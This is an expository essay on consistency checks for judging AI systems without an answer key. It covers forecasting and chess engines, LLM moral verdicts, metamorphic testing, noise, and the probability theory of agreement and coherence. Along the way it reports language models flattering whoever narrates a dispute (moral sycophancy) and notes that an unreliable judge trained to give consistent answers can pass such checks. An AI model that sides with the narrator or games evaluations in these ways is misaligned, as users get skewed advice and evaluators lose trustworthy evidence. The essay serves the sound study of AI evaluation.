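# Consistency checks on AI judgment where no answer key exists

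## Testing a judge whose answers cannot be checked

A consistency check tests a judge when nobody knows the correct answers. The tester asks a system several related questions and checks whether its answers relate to each other as the correct answers must, whatever those are. Researchers have run such checks on chess engines, AI forecasters and the moral verdicts of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

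404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives a simple example. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Language models tend to answer "no" when asked whether you should leave the call to help, and also "no" when asked whether you should stay on the call rather than help. These answers contradict each other, so a reader can tell that at least one is wrong without having any view on what one owes a roommate.

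*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with human participants on moral dilemmas. Some of the dilemmas came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The researchers asked both about taking an action and about not taking it. According to 404 Media, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

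*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer models with a tighter design, in which two versions of a dilemma are identical except that one says "approve" where the other says "oppose". The form of the question still affected the answers in some way in all 23 model configurations. When Huang let the models answer in their own words, 97.5% of the responses took a side, which makes it less likely that a model says "no" to both versions because it neither approves nor opposes. Huang also explains that a contradiction alone is hard to diagnose because a "yes" is a verdict, a particular word and an option in a particular position, and any of these may have affected the answer.

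### Why the answer may be out of reach

The ground truth of a question is the correct answer against which a judgment could be scored. It can be missing for different reasons. For a forecast, it is only temporarily unavailable. For example, nobody can score a prediction that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035 until that year.

A chess position has a correct evaluation, since the rules determine the result under best play, but working it out is beyond human ability. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can still tell how strong an engine is from the games it wins. But they can't pick out which of its individual evaluations are wrong.

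Moral and philosophical questions are even harder to check, because no agreed method would settle them now or later. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith's essay on making AI systems extend human concepts to unfamiliar cases, contrasts them with forecasts about the distant future, where one can at least grade the AI's short-range predictions. In ethics, Carlsmith writes, "you never get any empirical feedback of this kind". One can observe opinions converging, but that doesn't show they have converged on the right answer. Carlsmith also leaves open whether some of these questions, such as whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, have a single correct answer.

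Practical decisions can combine these difficulties. A court that keeps a suspect in jail will never find out whether the suspect would have committed a crime if released, and people may disagree about the fair decision even when they agree on the risk.

People already take moral advice from AI systems without being able to check whether it is right. In an interview with Dolan (2025), published as *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier mentioned that people rate language models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. These ratings measure readers' impressions of the advice rather than its soundness, and a system that argues better than its users could make a bad answer look good.

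The problem gets harder if AI systems come to judge better than people do. Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, such as whether some way of dealing with people amounts to manipulation. The situation may be too complicated to explain to a human, or there may be no time. The AI may also foresee that the human's answer would depend on how it described the case, so asking would settle very little. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system needs a test that doesn't require being the better judge. Consistency is a candidate because relations between questions are often much easier to see than the answers. An amateur who cannot evaluate a difficult chess position can still see that a second position is the same one with the colours swapped.

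### The form of a check

Fluri and colleagues state the idea in general terms. Call the system *f*, the questions *x*₁, *x*₂, … and their unknown correct answers *y*₁, *y*₂, …. A check consists of a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, such that whenever *P* holds of the questions, *Q* must hold of the correct answers. The system is consistent with respect to that pair if, for all questions,

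*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

The tester doesn't need the correct answers, the *y*'s. Suppose that, ahead of the 2026 football World Cup, a forecaster gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, which is the relation *P* between the two questions. *Q* requires the probability of surviving the group stage to be at least as high as the probability of winning. If the forecaster gave Argentina a 40% chance of surviving, at least one of its numbers was wrong, though nobody could tell which from the numbers alone.

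A check is sound if *Q* holds among the correct answers, so that every violation contains an error. Fluri and colleagues deliberately favoured soundness, even though this meant finding fewer mistakes. They used a language model to write some of their rewordings and checked the results by hand, but they allow that a few may describe a slightly different event from the original. Their definition also assumes that a correct answer exists, even if nobody knows it. Some philosophers dispute this for ethics, though no one does for chess or football, so anyone who proposes a moral check has to argue for its *Q* in a way that a chess tester does not.

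### Four families of check

The simplest consistency check is the paraphrase check, which rewords a question without changing its content and requires the same answer. In one pair from Fluri and colleagues' forecasting test, the first question is whether the Cavendish variety's share of world banana exports will fall below 50% by 2035, and the second is whether its contribution to those exports will drop under 50% before 2035. ("By" and "before" could be read as slightly different deadlines, and such a difference in meaning would make the check unsound.) Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were sensitive even to a change of labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

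A framing check tests whether a judge's verdict changes when a case is presented differently but the facts stay the same. The difference goes beyond wording. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer. It lies badly injured on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the judge is asked whether the driver should tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the judge is asked whether the driver should stop the friend. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version but gives it a quick death in the second. Eight models were tested on 218 such pairs, and they answered "no" to both questions in 6% to 55% of pairs, depending on the model.

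A double "no" is less clearly a mistake here than in the roommate case, because in one of the two situations the friend has already decided to act. Someone who thinks it worse to set a killing in motion than to let one happen could answer "no" both times without self-contradiction. The check is sound only if that distinction makes no moral difference.

Other checks use logic and probability to link questions with different content. The simplest link is negation. The probability that women will hold more than half the Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will hold half or less must add up to one. The World Cup example uses implication. A less obvious test uses conditional probabilities. The chance that two events A and B both happen equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, and also the probability of B times the probability of A given B. This is Bayes' rule,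 and a forecaster who supplies all four numbers has to make the two products match. Suppose it puts A at 50% and B given A at 90%, then B at 60% and A given B at 50%. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the first two make the chance of both events 45% and the last two make it 30%.

A similar test works when we can't say whether a decision is correct but can say how it should compare with another. Lawyers may disagree about whether a suspect should get bail, but a longer criminal record shouldn't turn a refusal into a grant. Fluri and colleagues observed GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, making that switch.

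Finally, symmetric cases differ only in a feature that everyone agrees is irrelevant. The chess position with its colours swapped is one example, because the side to move has the same prospects as before. For a moral example, suppose two flatmates fall out over the bills and each describes the quarrel to a chatbot, giving the same facts. If the chatbot tells each of them that the other is to blame, its verdict depends on who is asking. This is moral sycophancy, which *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes as siding with the narrator. A tester needs both conversations to see the contradiction, because a chatbot that sides with a single narrator may be correct.

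### Noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. A model's self-consistency is how often it gives the same answer when the tester asks many times. (*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) describes a method, also called self-consistency, of sampling several answers and keeping the most common one.) The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the tester repeats the question unchanged, and the flip rate is the share that change after a given alteration. A flip rate means little unless the tester compares it with the noise floor.

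*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested models on 2,939 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" The models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of questions when asked the identical question again. Small edits to the surface of the text flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range and so does not by itself show sensitivity to wording. Shifting the story's point of view flipped 24.3%, well above the range.

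On a set of questions that asked models to rate moral acceptability on a scale, Huang found that repeat noise made up about a tenth of the variation between equivalent forms in the median configuration. Fluri and colleagues asked the same forecasting question four times in identical words and concluded that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in their paraphrase check. Measuring noise helps identify the cause of a contradiction, but a contradiction caused by noise is still a failure. Fluri and colleagues argue that nobody should trust a model with a high-stakes decision if it often contradicts itself by chance.

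### From software testing to superhuman models

The method is older than language models. Software testers often have no practical test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed a way to keep testing without one. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But the tester can swap the start and destination and run the program again, and the distance must be the same. The tester can also pick a stop along the route and run the program on each of the two stretches, and the two distances must add up to the original. The swap works as a check only if every connection runs in both directions, because a correct program could fail it in a network with one-way streets.

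Chen and colleagues thought that testers were wasting information because they usually looked no further at a test that found no error. They proposed assuming that the program has a fault even though its output looks correct, and using that output to build the next test. In another of their examples, a program searches the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 for the number 25 and correctly reports the sixth place. The next tests search for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, and the program finds neither because an error in one line makes it skip entries.

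*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies this kind of test to language tasks such as identifying the logical relationship between two sentences. A tester can find a fault by comparing the model's answers to two related inputs, without knowing the correct answer to either, although an answer key detects more faults when one is available.

Fluri and colleagues describe their 2023 proposal as a form of metamorphic testing. Much of the earlier work on machine learning had checked that a model's output stayed the same under harmless changes, in areas where correct answers existed but were expensive to collect. Fluri and colleagues used a wider range of relations and applied the method to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge. They were concerned with future systems that would outperform people at reasoning and decision-making. Since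 they saw few such systems outside games in 2023, they tested superhuman chess engines alongside language models that made forecasts and legal judgments, and found contradictions in all three areas. They expected contradictions to become rarer as models improved, but warned that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". Chen and colleagues had made the same point in 1998 about programs that check other programs' outputs. They wrote that a rejected output is definitely incorrect, but an accepted one may be incorrect too.

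## What a failed check proves and what a passed check proves

A tester learns more from a failed consistency check than from a passed one. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, illustrates this with two experts who take the same test. If their answers differ anywhere, they can't both have a perfect score, but if all their answers match, they could both have any score from zero to full marks. The same is true of one judge who answers several related questions.

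### From a contradiction to an error

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether it is permissible to read a partner's private messages on suspicion of an affair, and it answers "yes". In a new conversation, the same person asks whether doing this is wrong, and the chatbot answers "yes" again. The inference from these two answers to an error needs three premises:

- The questions are related as the tester claims. Here, "wrong" has to mean "not permissible".
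- The outputs are meant as answers to those questions. A "yes" that only acknowledges the question, as in "Yes, that's a hard situation", is not a verdict.
- The correct answers cannot conflict. Whatever the truth about reading messages, the correct answer to one question is "yes" and to the other "no".

If both of the chatbot's answers were correct, one of them would be "no". Neither is "no", so at least one is wrong. Anyone who accepts the premises has to accept this conclusion. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the software-testing method, describes the required relation as a necessary condition of correctness.

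The premises can fail even for simple factual questions. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, three researchers reviewed more than 900 violations by hand and judged only about 62% of them to be real errors. The most common problem was that a program had changed a question too much or too little, for instance by turning "capital" into "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) calls unintended changes of this kind "meaning drift". The comparison software caused other false alarms because it sometimes failed to recognise that two replies both meant "unknown". Some questions also had more than one correct answer. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gave one answer first and the other later had made no mistake.

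The third premise can also fail when predictions influence events. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a prediction of survival may keep the bank open, so either prediction would be correct if the system made it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't allow for cases like this. Philosophers also disagree about whether correct moral answers can conflict.

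A tester can make the premises safer by choosing simpler questions. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, asked three small language models for the probabilities of opposite claims. In a simulated network of agents who influence each other's opinions, one model's paired probabilities added up to 1.18 on average. They found a similar excess with real claims from fact-checking organisations, but some of those claims and their negations differed slightly in tense or modality. They therefore wrote 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each, such as one in which a token is either red or blue. All three models failed the check there as well.

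### Which answer is wrong

A failed check doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Engineers face the same problem with machines, and Wassermann's *Local Diagnosis* explains a theory of it that Raymond Reiter published in 1987. In one of Wassermann's examples, component Y reverses a signal, so its output is on when its input is off. That output feeds component Z, which should switch on whenever any of its inputs is on. An engineer sees that Y's input and Z's output are both off. If both components worked, Z's output would be on, so at least one of them must be faulty, but the observation gives no reason to suspect one more than the other.

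When contradictions overlap, a tester can't count each one as a separate error. Suppose a judge's answer A contradicts both its answer B and its answer C. Either A is wrong, or B and C both are, so the two contradictions prove only that the judge made at least one error. If the judge reached B and C by the same bad reasoning, it may be just as likely that both are wrong as that A is, even though that would take two mistakes instead of one.

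Finding the cause is harder still. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that when ordinary software fails a test, the programmer is led to a place in the code, but the cause of a language model's contradiction may lie somewhere in billions of parameters. Corrada-Emmanuel compares consistency tests to smoke alarms, which signal a problem without showing its cause or how to fix it. He adds that they can't even establish that a correct set of answers exists. A contradiction shows that no possible answer key would make all of the judge's answers correct, and this is true even if the questions have no answer key.

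### What "wrong" means for a probability

What a contradiction proves is less obvious when the answers are probabilities. A forecaster who gave an event a 60% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it didn't happen. But the forecaster who gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage was wrong in the sense that another forecast was certain to do better.

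We can see this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and its outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The table shows the sum of the two squared gaps for the original forecast and for one that gives 45% for both questions.

| Outcome | 50% to win, 40% to survive | 45% for both |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina wins | 0.610 | 0.605 |
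| Argentina survives the group stage but doesn't win | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Argentina goes out in the group stage | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The second forecast has the lower penalty in every row, so it was clear before the tournament that it was better. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) that whenever a set of probabilities breaks the laws of probability, some set that obeys them has a lower penalty however events turn out. The theorem covers every continuous scoring rule under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state their real beliefs.

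The other half of the theorem is that if a forecast obeys the laws of probability, no rival does at least as well in every outcome. A forecaster who gave Argentina a 1% chance of winning and a 2% chance of surviving the group stage could not be faulted this way, since those numbers do well if the team goes out early. Criticising them requires some knowledge of football.

The guarantee also applies only to the total penalty. Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 30% chance of not happening. Changing these to 80% and 20% lowers the total penalty whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, the original 90% was the better answer to the first question. Imel and Qi made repairs of this kind in their simulations. By the last round, the repaired answers beat the better of the two original wordings for only one of the three models.

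### From some errors to an unreliable judge

A single contradiction proves that at least one of the judge's answers is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the judge is unreliable. A judge that makes one mistake in ten thousand answers may still be the best available. Calling a judge unreliable requires an estimate of how often it is wrong.

Contradictions set a lower limit on the number of wrong answers. Suppose a judge answers 100 pairs of questions, with no question in more than one pair, and contradicts itself in 20 of them. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong and the judge's accuracy is at most 90%. If the judge never contradicts itself, the lower limit is zero, but the answers in each pair could be both right or both wrong, so the number of wrong answers could range from 0 to 200.

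If a judge says "yes" to both a yes-or-no question and its negation, exactly one of those answers is right. A judge that contradicts itself this way in all 100 pairs of questions is therefore right exactly half the time, while one that never does so might be right every time or never. Each contradiction raises the minimum number of wrong answers by one and lowers the maximum by one, so with 20 contradictions, between 20 and 180 of the 200 answers are wrong.

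These limits apply only to the questions the tester asked. To say anything about the judge's other answers, the tester needs questions that resemble the ones the judge will face in use. When Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, a search for positions likely to confuse it found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as a random sample did. Each contradiction was a real error, but their frequency in such a search doesn't show how often the engine goes wrong in ordinary games.

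### Reversing every answer

A judge can pass every paraphrase and negation check and still be wrong on every question. Suppose a judge answers a long list of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we then change every "yes" to "no" and every "no" to "yes". All the new answers are wrong, but paraphrases still get the same answer and a question and its negation still get opposite answers, so the check results are identical. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about machines that sort items into categories, arguing that a record of their decisions alone gives no reason to prefer one label over another.

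Implication checks are less symmetrical, because reversing every answer can make a consistent set inconsistent. For example, ten questions might ask whether it is permissible to kill one innocent person to save one other, two others, and so on up to ten. If saving more people can't make the killing harder to justify, a "yes" for any number requires a "yes" for every larger number. If the correct answer is "no" up to four and "yes" from five onwards, reversing everything gives "yes" up to four and "no" from five onwards, which the check rules out.

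There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and only eleven pass the check. Those eleven are the positions that people disagree about, from "never, even to save ten" to "always, even to save one", with a threshold at every number in between. At most one of them is entirely correct. Adding the ten opposite questions, which ask whether the killing is wrong, raises the number of possible sets of answers to more than a million, but still exactly eleven pass.

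### What a pass is worth

A pass can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how easily a bad judge could have passed. Suppose 100 reliable judges and 100 unreliable ones take the same set of checks. Reliable judges make occasional mistakes, so 95% of them pass. In one scenario, 20% of the unreliable judges pass. In a second, they have learned to give consistent answers, and 90% pass.

| Result | Reliable judges | Unreliable judges | Chance that a judge with this result is reliable |
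|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, when 20% of unreliable judges pass | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| Fail, when 20% of unreliable judges pass | 5 | 80 | 6% |
| Pass, when 90% of unreliable judges pass | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| Fail, when 90% of unreliable judges pass | 5 | 10 | 33% |

Before the checks, each judge had a 50% chance of being reliable. A pass raises this to 83% in the first version but barely raises it in the second. A failure lowers it to 6% in the first version but only to 33% in the second, because after the learning few judges of either sort fail. A failure still proves that the judge made an error, as long as the check was sound, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the judge's answers.

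Passing a consistency check can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* reports roughly 560,000 tests on questions with known answers, so the researchers could compare consistency with correctness. The model's answer to the original question was wrong in about 37% of all tests and about 34% of the tests it passed. A model that misunderstood the original question usually misunderstood the altered one in a similar way, so the two wrong answers agreed.

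*Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2026) develops a principle of this kind for statistics. Results support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Mayo contrasts this with the Bayes factor, a popular method that compares how probable the results are under two rival hypotheses. By that method, seeing a white swan overwhelmingly favors "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black". But it hardly tests the 90% figure, because a white swan fits many other percentages.

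A tester can make the same mistake with consistency. A judge that answers at random passes all of twenty yes-or-no paraphrase checks about once in a million attempts, so passing all twenty is strong evidence that a judge isn't guessing. But it is no evidence that the judge isn't following a mistaken rule, since a judge that did so consistently would pass every time. The example of the 200 judges avoids this problem by putting all the unreliable judges in one group. The 20% is then an average over guessers, biased judges and judges that consistently follow bad rules, and a tester rarely knows the proportion of each.

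Mayo also objects that Bayes factors ignore how researchers selected their results. If a company runs fifty consistency checks on a model and publishes only the ten that it passed, readers who don't know about the other forty will think too well of the model. Supporters of Bayes factors reply that the evidence lies entirely in how well each hypothesis predicted the observed data. But it seems hard to deny that the forty missing results matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

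A test can be designed so that a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) presents such a test for algorithms that may be predicting the wrong thing, such as an admissions system that predicts applicants' race better than their success. The test treats an algorithm as faulty until the data show otherwise, and a faulty one is unlikely to pass. A pass is therefore evidence that the algorithm doesn't have this fault, while a failure is inconclusive. In Coston's admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. The test needs records of a relevant outcome, such as students' later grades, and similar records rarely exist for moral verdicts.

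### Passing without judging well

Some judges pass because their answers contain no information. A forecaster that says 50% to everything never contradicts itself on a paraphrase or a negation. Imel and Qi note that its squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) lists ten checks with a formula for each. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of them. The three it fails involve multiplying probabilities or adding up separate possibilities. For example, it gives a 50% chance to one event, to a second event given the first, and to both happening, when the chance of both should be 25%. Using several kinds of check makes such a forecaster easier to detect, and Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a wide variety of them would be hard without a consistent picture of the world.

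Consistent answers can still be false. A forecaster could invent a detailed history of the next ten years and answer every question from it, giving 100% to whatever happens in the story and 0% to everything else. The forecaster would pass all ten checks, because events in a possible world can't contradict each other, but the forecasts would be terrible. A moral judge could also be consistent and wrong by deciding every quarrel in favour of the older person. Its verdicts would stay consistent when the question was reworded or negated, or when the narrator changed.

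Careless scoring can also produce passes that prove nothing. Imel and Qi describe a forecaster that answers either 20% or 80% at random. Over many trials, its answers to a question and to the opposite question both average 50%, so the averages add up to 100%. But the sums of the individual pairs are off from 100% by an average of 30 percentage points. A tester who averages the answers before comparing them would give this forecaster a perfect score.

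Even a demanding set of checks covers only some of the relations between questions. Fluri and colleagues observe that one counterexample shows a model is inconsistent, but that proving it is consistent is usually very hard. Contradictions may also appear only in larger groups of answers. For example, a judge might answer that at least one of three flatmates is to blame for a broken window, but then clear each of them in turn. Any three of these four answers can be true together, but all four can't. A list of 100 questions contains 4,950 pairs and almost four million groups of four, and a tester could also reword each question in countless ways.

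If a tester draws 100 pairs at random and finds no contradictions, the tester can be fairly confident that the model contradicts itself in less than 3% of all the pairs that might have been drawn. At a rate of 3%, a sample of that size would contain no contradictions only about 5% of the time. Any share of the model's answers could still be wrong, including all of them.

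## When agreement between answers is evidence of truth

Consistent answers can all be wrong, yet people often treat agreement as evidence. If two strangers separately describe the same getaway car, the police have more reason to look for that car than if only one had come forward.

Suppose two witnesses say whether a traffic light was red, and it was equally likely to be red or not. Each witness is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, so when one is wrong, the other is no more likely to be wrong than usual. Both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They therefore agree 68% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64/68).

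Suppose two witnesses answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If the second always copies the first, their agreed answers are still right 80% of the time, so the second report adds nothing. If the second copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, an agreed answer is right 86% of the time. Agreement is also no evidence of truth if each witness is right only half the time, because they are both wrong as often as they are both right.

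The starting odds matter too. If a claim has only a 1% chance of being true, and two independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time both report it, the chance rises to about 14%.

### One model and two wordings

In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer compares two witnesses who independently assert the same thing with a single witness who asserts it twice, where the repetition adds no support. A language model that answers two paraphrases of a question is closer to the single witness, since an error it learned in training can affect both answers.

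Some of a model's errors come from the wording of the question, so the model is not exactly like the single witness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings each. On ten of them it has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer both times. On the other ninety, each wording independently has a one-in-nine chance of producing a wrong answer. This model is right 80% of the time, like the witnesses. When its two answers agree, they are right 86% of the time, compared with 94% for the independent witnesses.

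More wordings help only up to a point. If the tester takes the majority answer over a large number of wordings, the model gets 90% of the questions right, because it repeats its ten learned errors however the questions are worded. If the tester instead keeps only the questions on which ten wordings all produce the same answer, just 73% of those answers are right, because chance slips remove many of the correct answers and none of the learned errors.

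A tester could ask a second model instead, but this helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Warmbrand (2003) warns in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* that if one computer program is checked against another, both probably contain any mistake that programmers commonly make. Language models trained on much of the same text could similarly share errors.

### Do the witnesses need any credibility of their own?

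Philosophers have studied agreeing witnesses because of coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. An old objection is that many coherent systems of belief contradict one another, like the eleven consistent positions on killing one person to save others. Olsson's (2025) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes how the debate turned to witnesses and probability.

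C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that even rather unreliable witnesses can establish a story if they tell it independently, because there are so many false stories that liars or guessers would be unlikely to pick the same one. Olsson later turned this into a model, which Poston (2021) sets out in detail in *Coherence & Confirmation*. Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. There is a 10% chance that two witnesses both stood close enough to identify the culprit without error. Otherwise, both stood too far away and name a suspect at random.

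Suppose a witness names Forbes, one of many suspects, and this raises the chance that he is guilty from 1% to about 11%. If a second witness also names him, the chance rises to 92%, because two witnesses who were guessing would rarely both pick him. With only two suspects, the same two reports raise the chance of his guilt from 50% to just 59%. Many moral checks resemble the two-suspect case because they ask for a "yes" or a "no", so two bad answers can easily match.

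The jump to 92% also depends on the guesses being random. If distant witnesses always name Forbes because he has a criminal record, two reports against him raise the chance of his guilt only from 1% to 1.1%. A language model's errors may be more like this prejudice than like random guesses. For example, Cheung, Maier and Lieder measured a tendency to answer "no", which would push wrong answers to different dilemmas in the same direction.

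Lewis thought that each report needed at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, then a leading coherentist, replied in 1985 that none was needed as long as the witnesses were independent. Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 used probability theory to argue that BonJour was wrong. If a single report doesn't change the probability of a claim, the witness is as likely to make that report when the claim is false as when it is true. For independent witnesses, the likelihood of both reports is the product of their separate likelihoods, so two such reports together are also equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and their agreement doesn't change the claim's probability.

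Huemer later withdrew his objection, because BonJour's claim can be true if "independent" means something weaker. For example, two witnesses might each say "red" half the time whatever the colour of the light, but always give matching answers when it was red and different answers when it wasn't. One report alone is no evidence of the colour, but the two together show whether the light was red. However, Huemer points out that in examples like this, absurdly, the witnesses' agreement is evidence that the light was red even if both decline to say so.

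To avoid this, Huemer instead proposes that a report has no credibility of its own if it doesn't change the probability when the other witness fails to back it up. But the 80% witnesses from the traffic-light example meet this condition. When one says "red" and the other says "not red", the reports cancel out and the chance of red stays at 50%. Each of those witnesses is clearly credible when heard alone, so the new condition seems too weak to support BonJour. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he no longer thinks probability theory refutes it.

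Poston also defends BonJour with a story about a snake. One night he noticed an odd shadow in his young son's room and ignored it. The boy later said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said "Oh, it's a snake" while they were playing. The children often pretended to see animals, so Poston says none of these events would have moved him on its own. Together they made him search the room, and he found a snake. He concludes that coherence can change how much weight each report deserves.

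In Olsson's model, someone who is completely unmoved by a single report must be certain that the witnesses are guessing. The standard rule for updating probabilities never lets that certainty fall, so Poston adopts a revised rule that does. His critics reply that an ideal reasoner would have become very slightly more suspicious of a snake each time. This dispute matters little for people testing AI, because few of them are certain that a model's answers are guesses. Someone who gives the model even a small chance of being reliable can follow Lewis's reasoning, but still has to rule out a shared prejudice.

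### More coherent but less probable

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick adds that Tweety is a penguin. But all three claims can't be more likely to be true together than the first two, since each added claim could be wrong.

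Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this ignores the reports. Suppose that, before anyone spoke, there was a 1% chance that Tweety was a penguin, a 1% chance of another flightless bird, a 48% chance of a bird that flies and a 50% chance of some other animal that doesn't fly. Suppose also that each speaker independently makes their report with 80% probability if it is true and 20% if it is false. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both are right is about 8%. After Rick has spoken, the chance that all three are right is about 14%. The longer story is now more probable than the shorter one was before Rick spoke, because another witness supports it.

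This matters when a tester points out that two of a chatbot's verdicts seem to conflict, and the chatbot responds with a distinction that reconciles them. The distinction makes the verdicts more coherent, but it comes from the same chatbot that gave them. In the Tweety example, that would be like Jane making up the penguin to save her story.

Coherentists hoped for a general measure of coherence that would always rank one set of claims above another only if it was at least as likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann (2006) showed in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* that no measure can do this, even when each claim has its own witness and the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. They compared two sets of three claims that had the same 5% chance of being entirely true before anyone reported them.

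| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| No claim is false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one claim is false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two claims are false | 10% | 70% |
| All three claims are false | 55% | 5% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from good witnesses | 61% | 65% |
| Chance that all are true, after reports from weak witnesses | 17% | 15% |

A good witness is ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a weak one is twice as likely. Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes together, so the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in Set A. Weak witnesses make two mistakes together much more often, which counts against Set B. Set B is therefore more likely to be true when the witnesses are good, and Set A when they are weak, so whichever set we call more coherent, one of these cases is a counterexample. With only two claims in each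 set, the existing measures avoid this problem if the starting probability and the reliability are held fixed.

Olsson proved a related theorem for two witnesses who assert the same claim. In his model of the suspects, if there is a 50% chance that the witnesses are reliable, their agreement raises the probability of a claim that started at 10% to 92%, and of one that started at 50% to 83%. If the chance that they are reliable is only 10%, the final figures are 57% and 59%, so the order reverses. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji has proposed a measure that gives agreement on the claim that started at 10% a score of 10, and agreement on the other a score of 2. At the lower reliability, the claim with the higher score is less likely to be true. A rival measure gives every case of complete agreement the same score, which avoids the reversal but doesn't separate the two cases.

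Some philosophers reject the theorems' assumptions. Huemer argues that when two sets of claims are compared, other things are equal only if each claim in one set starts out as probable as its counterpart in the other. With that condition added, Bovens and Hartmann's proof no longer works. Stefan Schubert has warned that holding more and more things fixed could make the link between coherence and truth hold by definition. Huemer also denies that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. If it did, two reports of the same claim from one witness would be as coherent as two from independent witnesses.

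Others accept the theorems but think coherence is still useful. Shogenji has tried to explain why it appears to indicate truth. Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, on almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set is usually also more probable. Bovens and Hartmann suspect that the mistake is to expect a complete ranking, since it may not always make sense to ask which of two sets is more coherent.

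Agreement can still be useful evidence, since the calculations behind the theorems include many cases in which it greatly raises the probability of a claim. But the theorems make it unwise to rank AI systems by a coherence score and trust the highest, because the value of a given score depends on how reliable the systems are, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

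If judges make independent errors, a tester can work out how reliable they are without knowing a single correct answer. Suppose that three judges answer many yes-or-no questions, that all have the same error rate *e*, and that each pair agrees 82% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.82.

This equation has two solutions, 10% and 90%, and the judges' answers fit both equally well. The tester has to assume that the judges do better than chance to conclude that the correct solution is 10%.

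The third judge is useful when the error rates differ. For judges with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ who agree at a rate *a*, the same reasoning gives

2*a* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).
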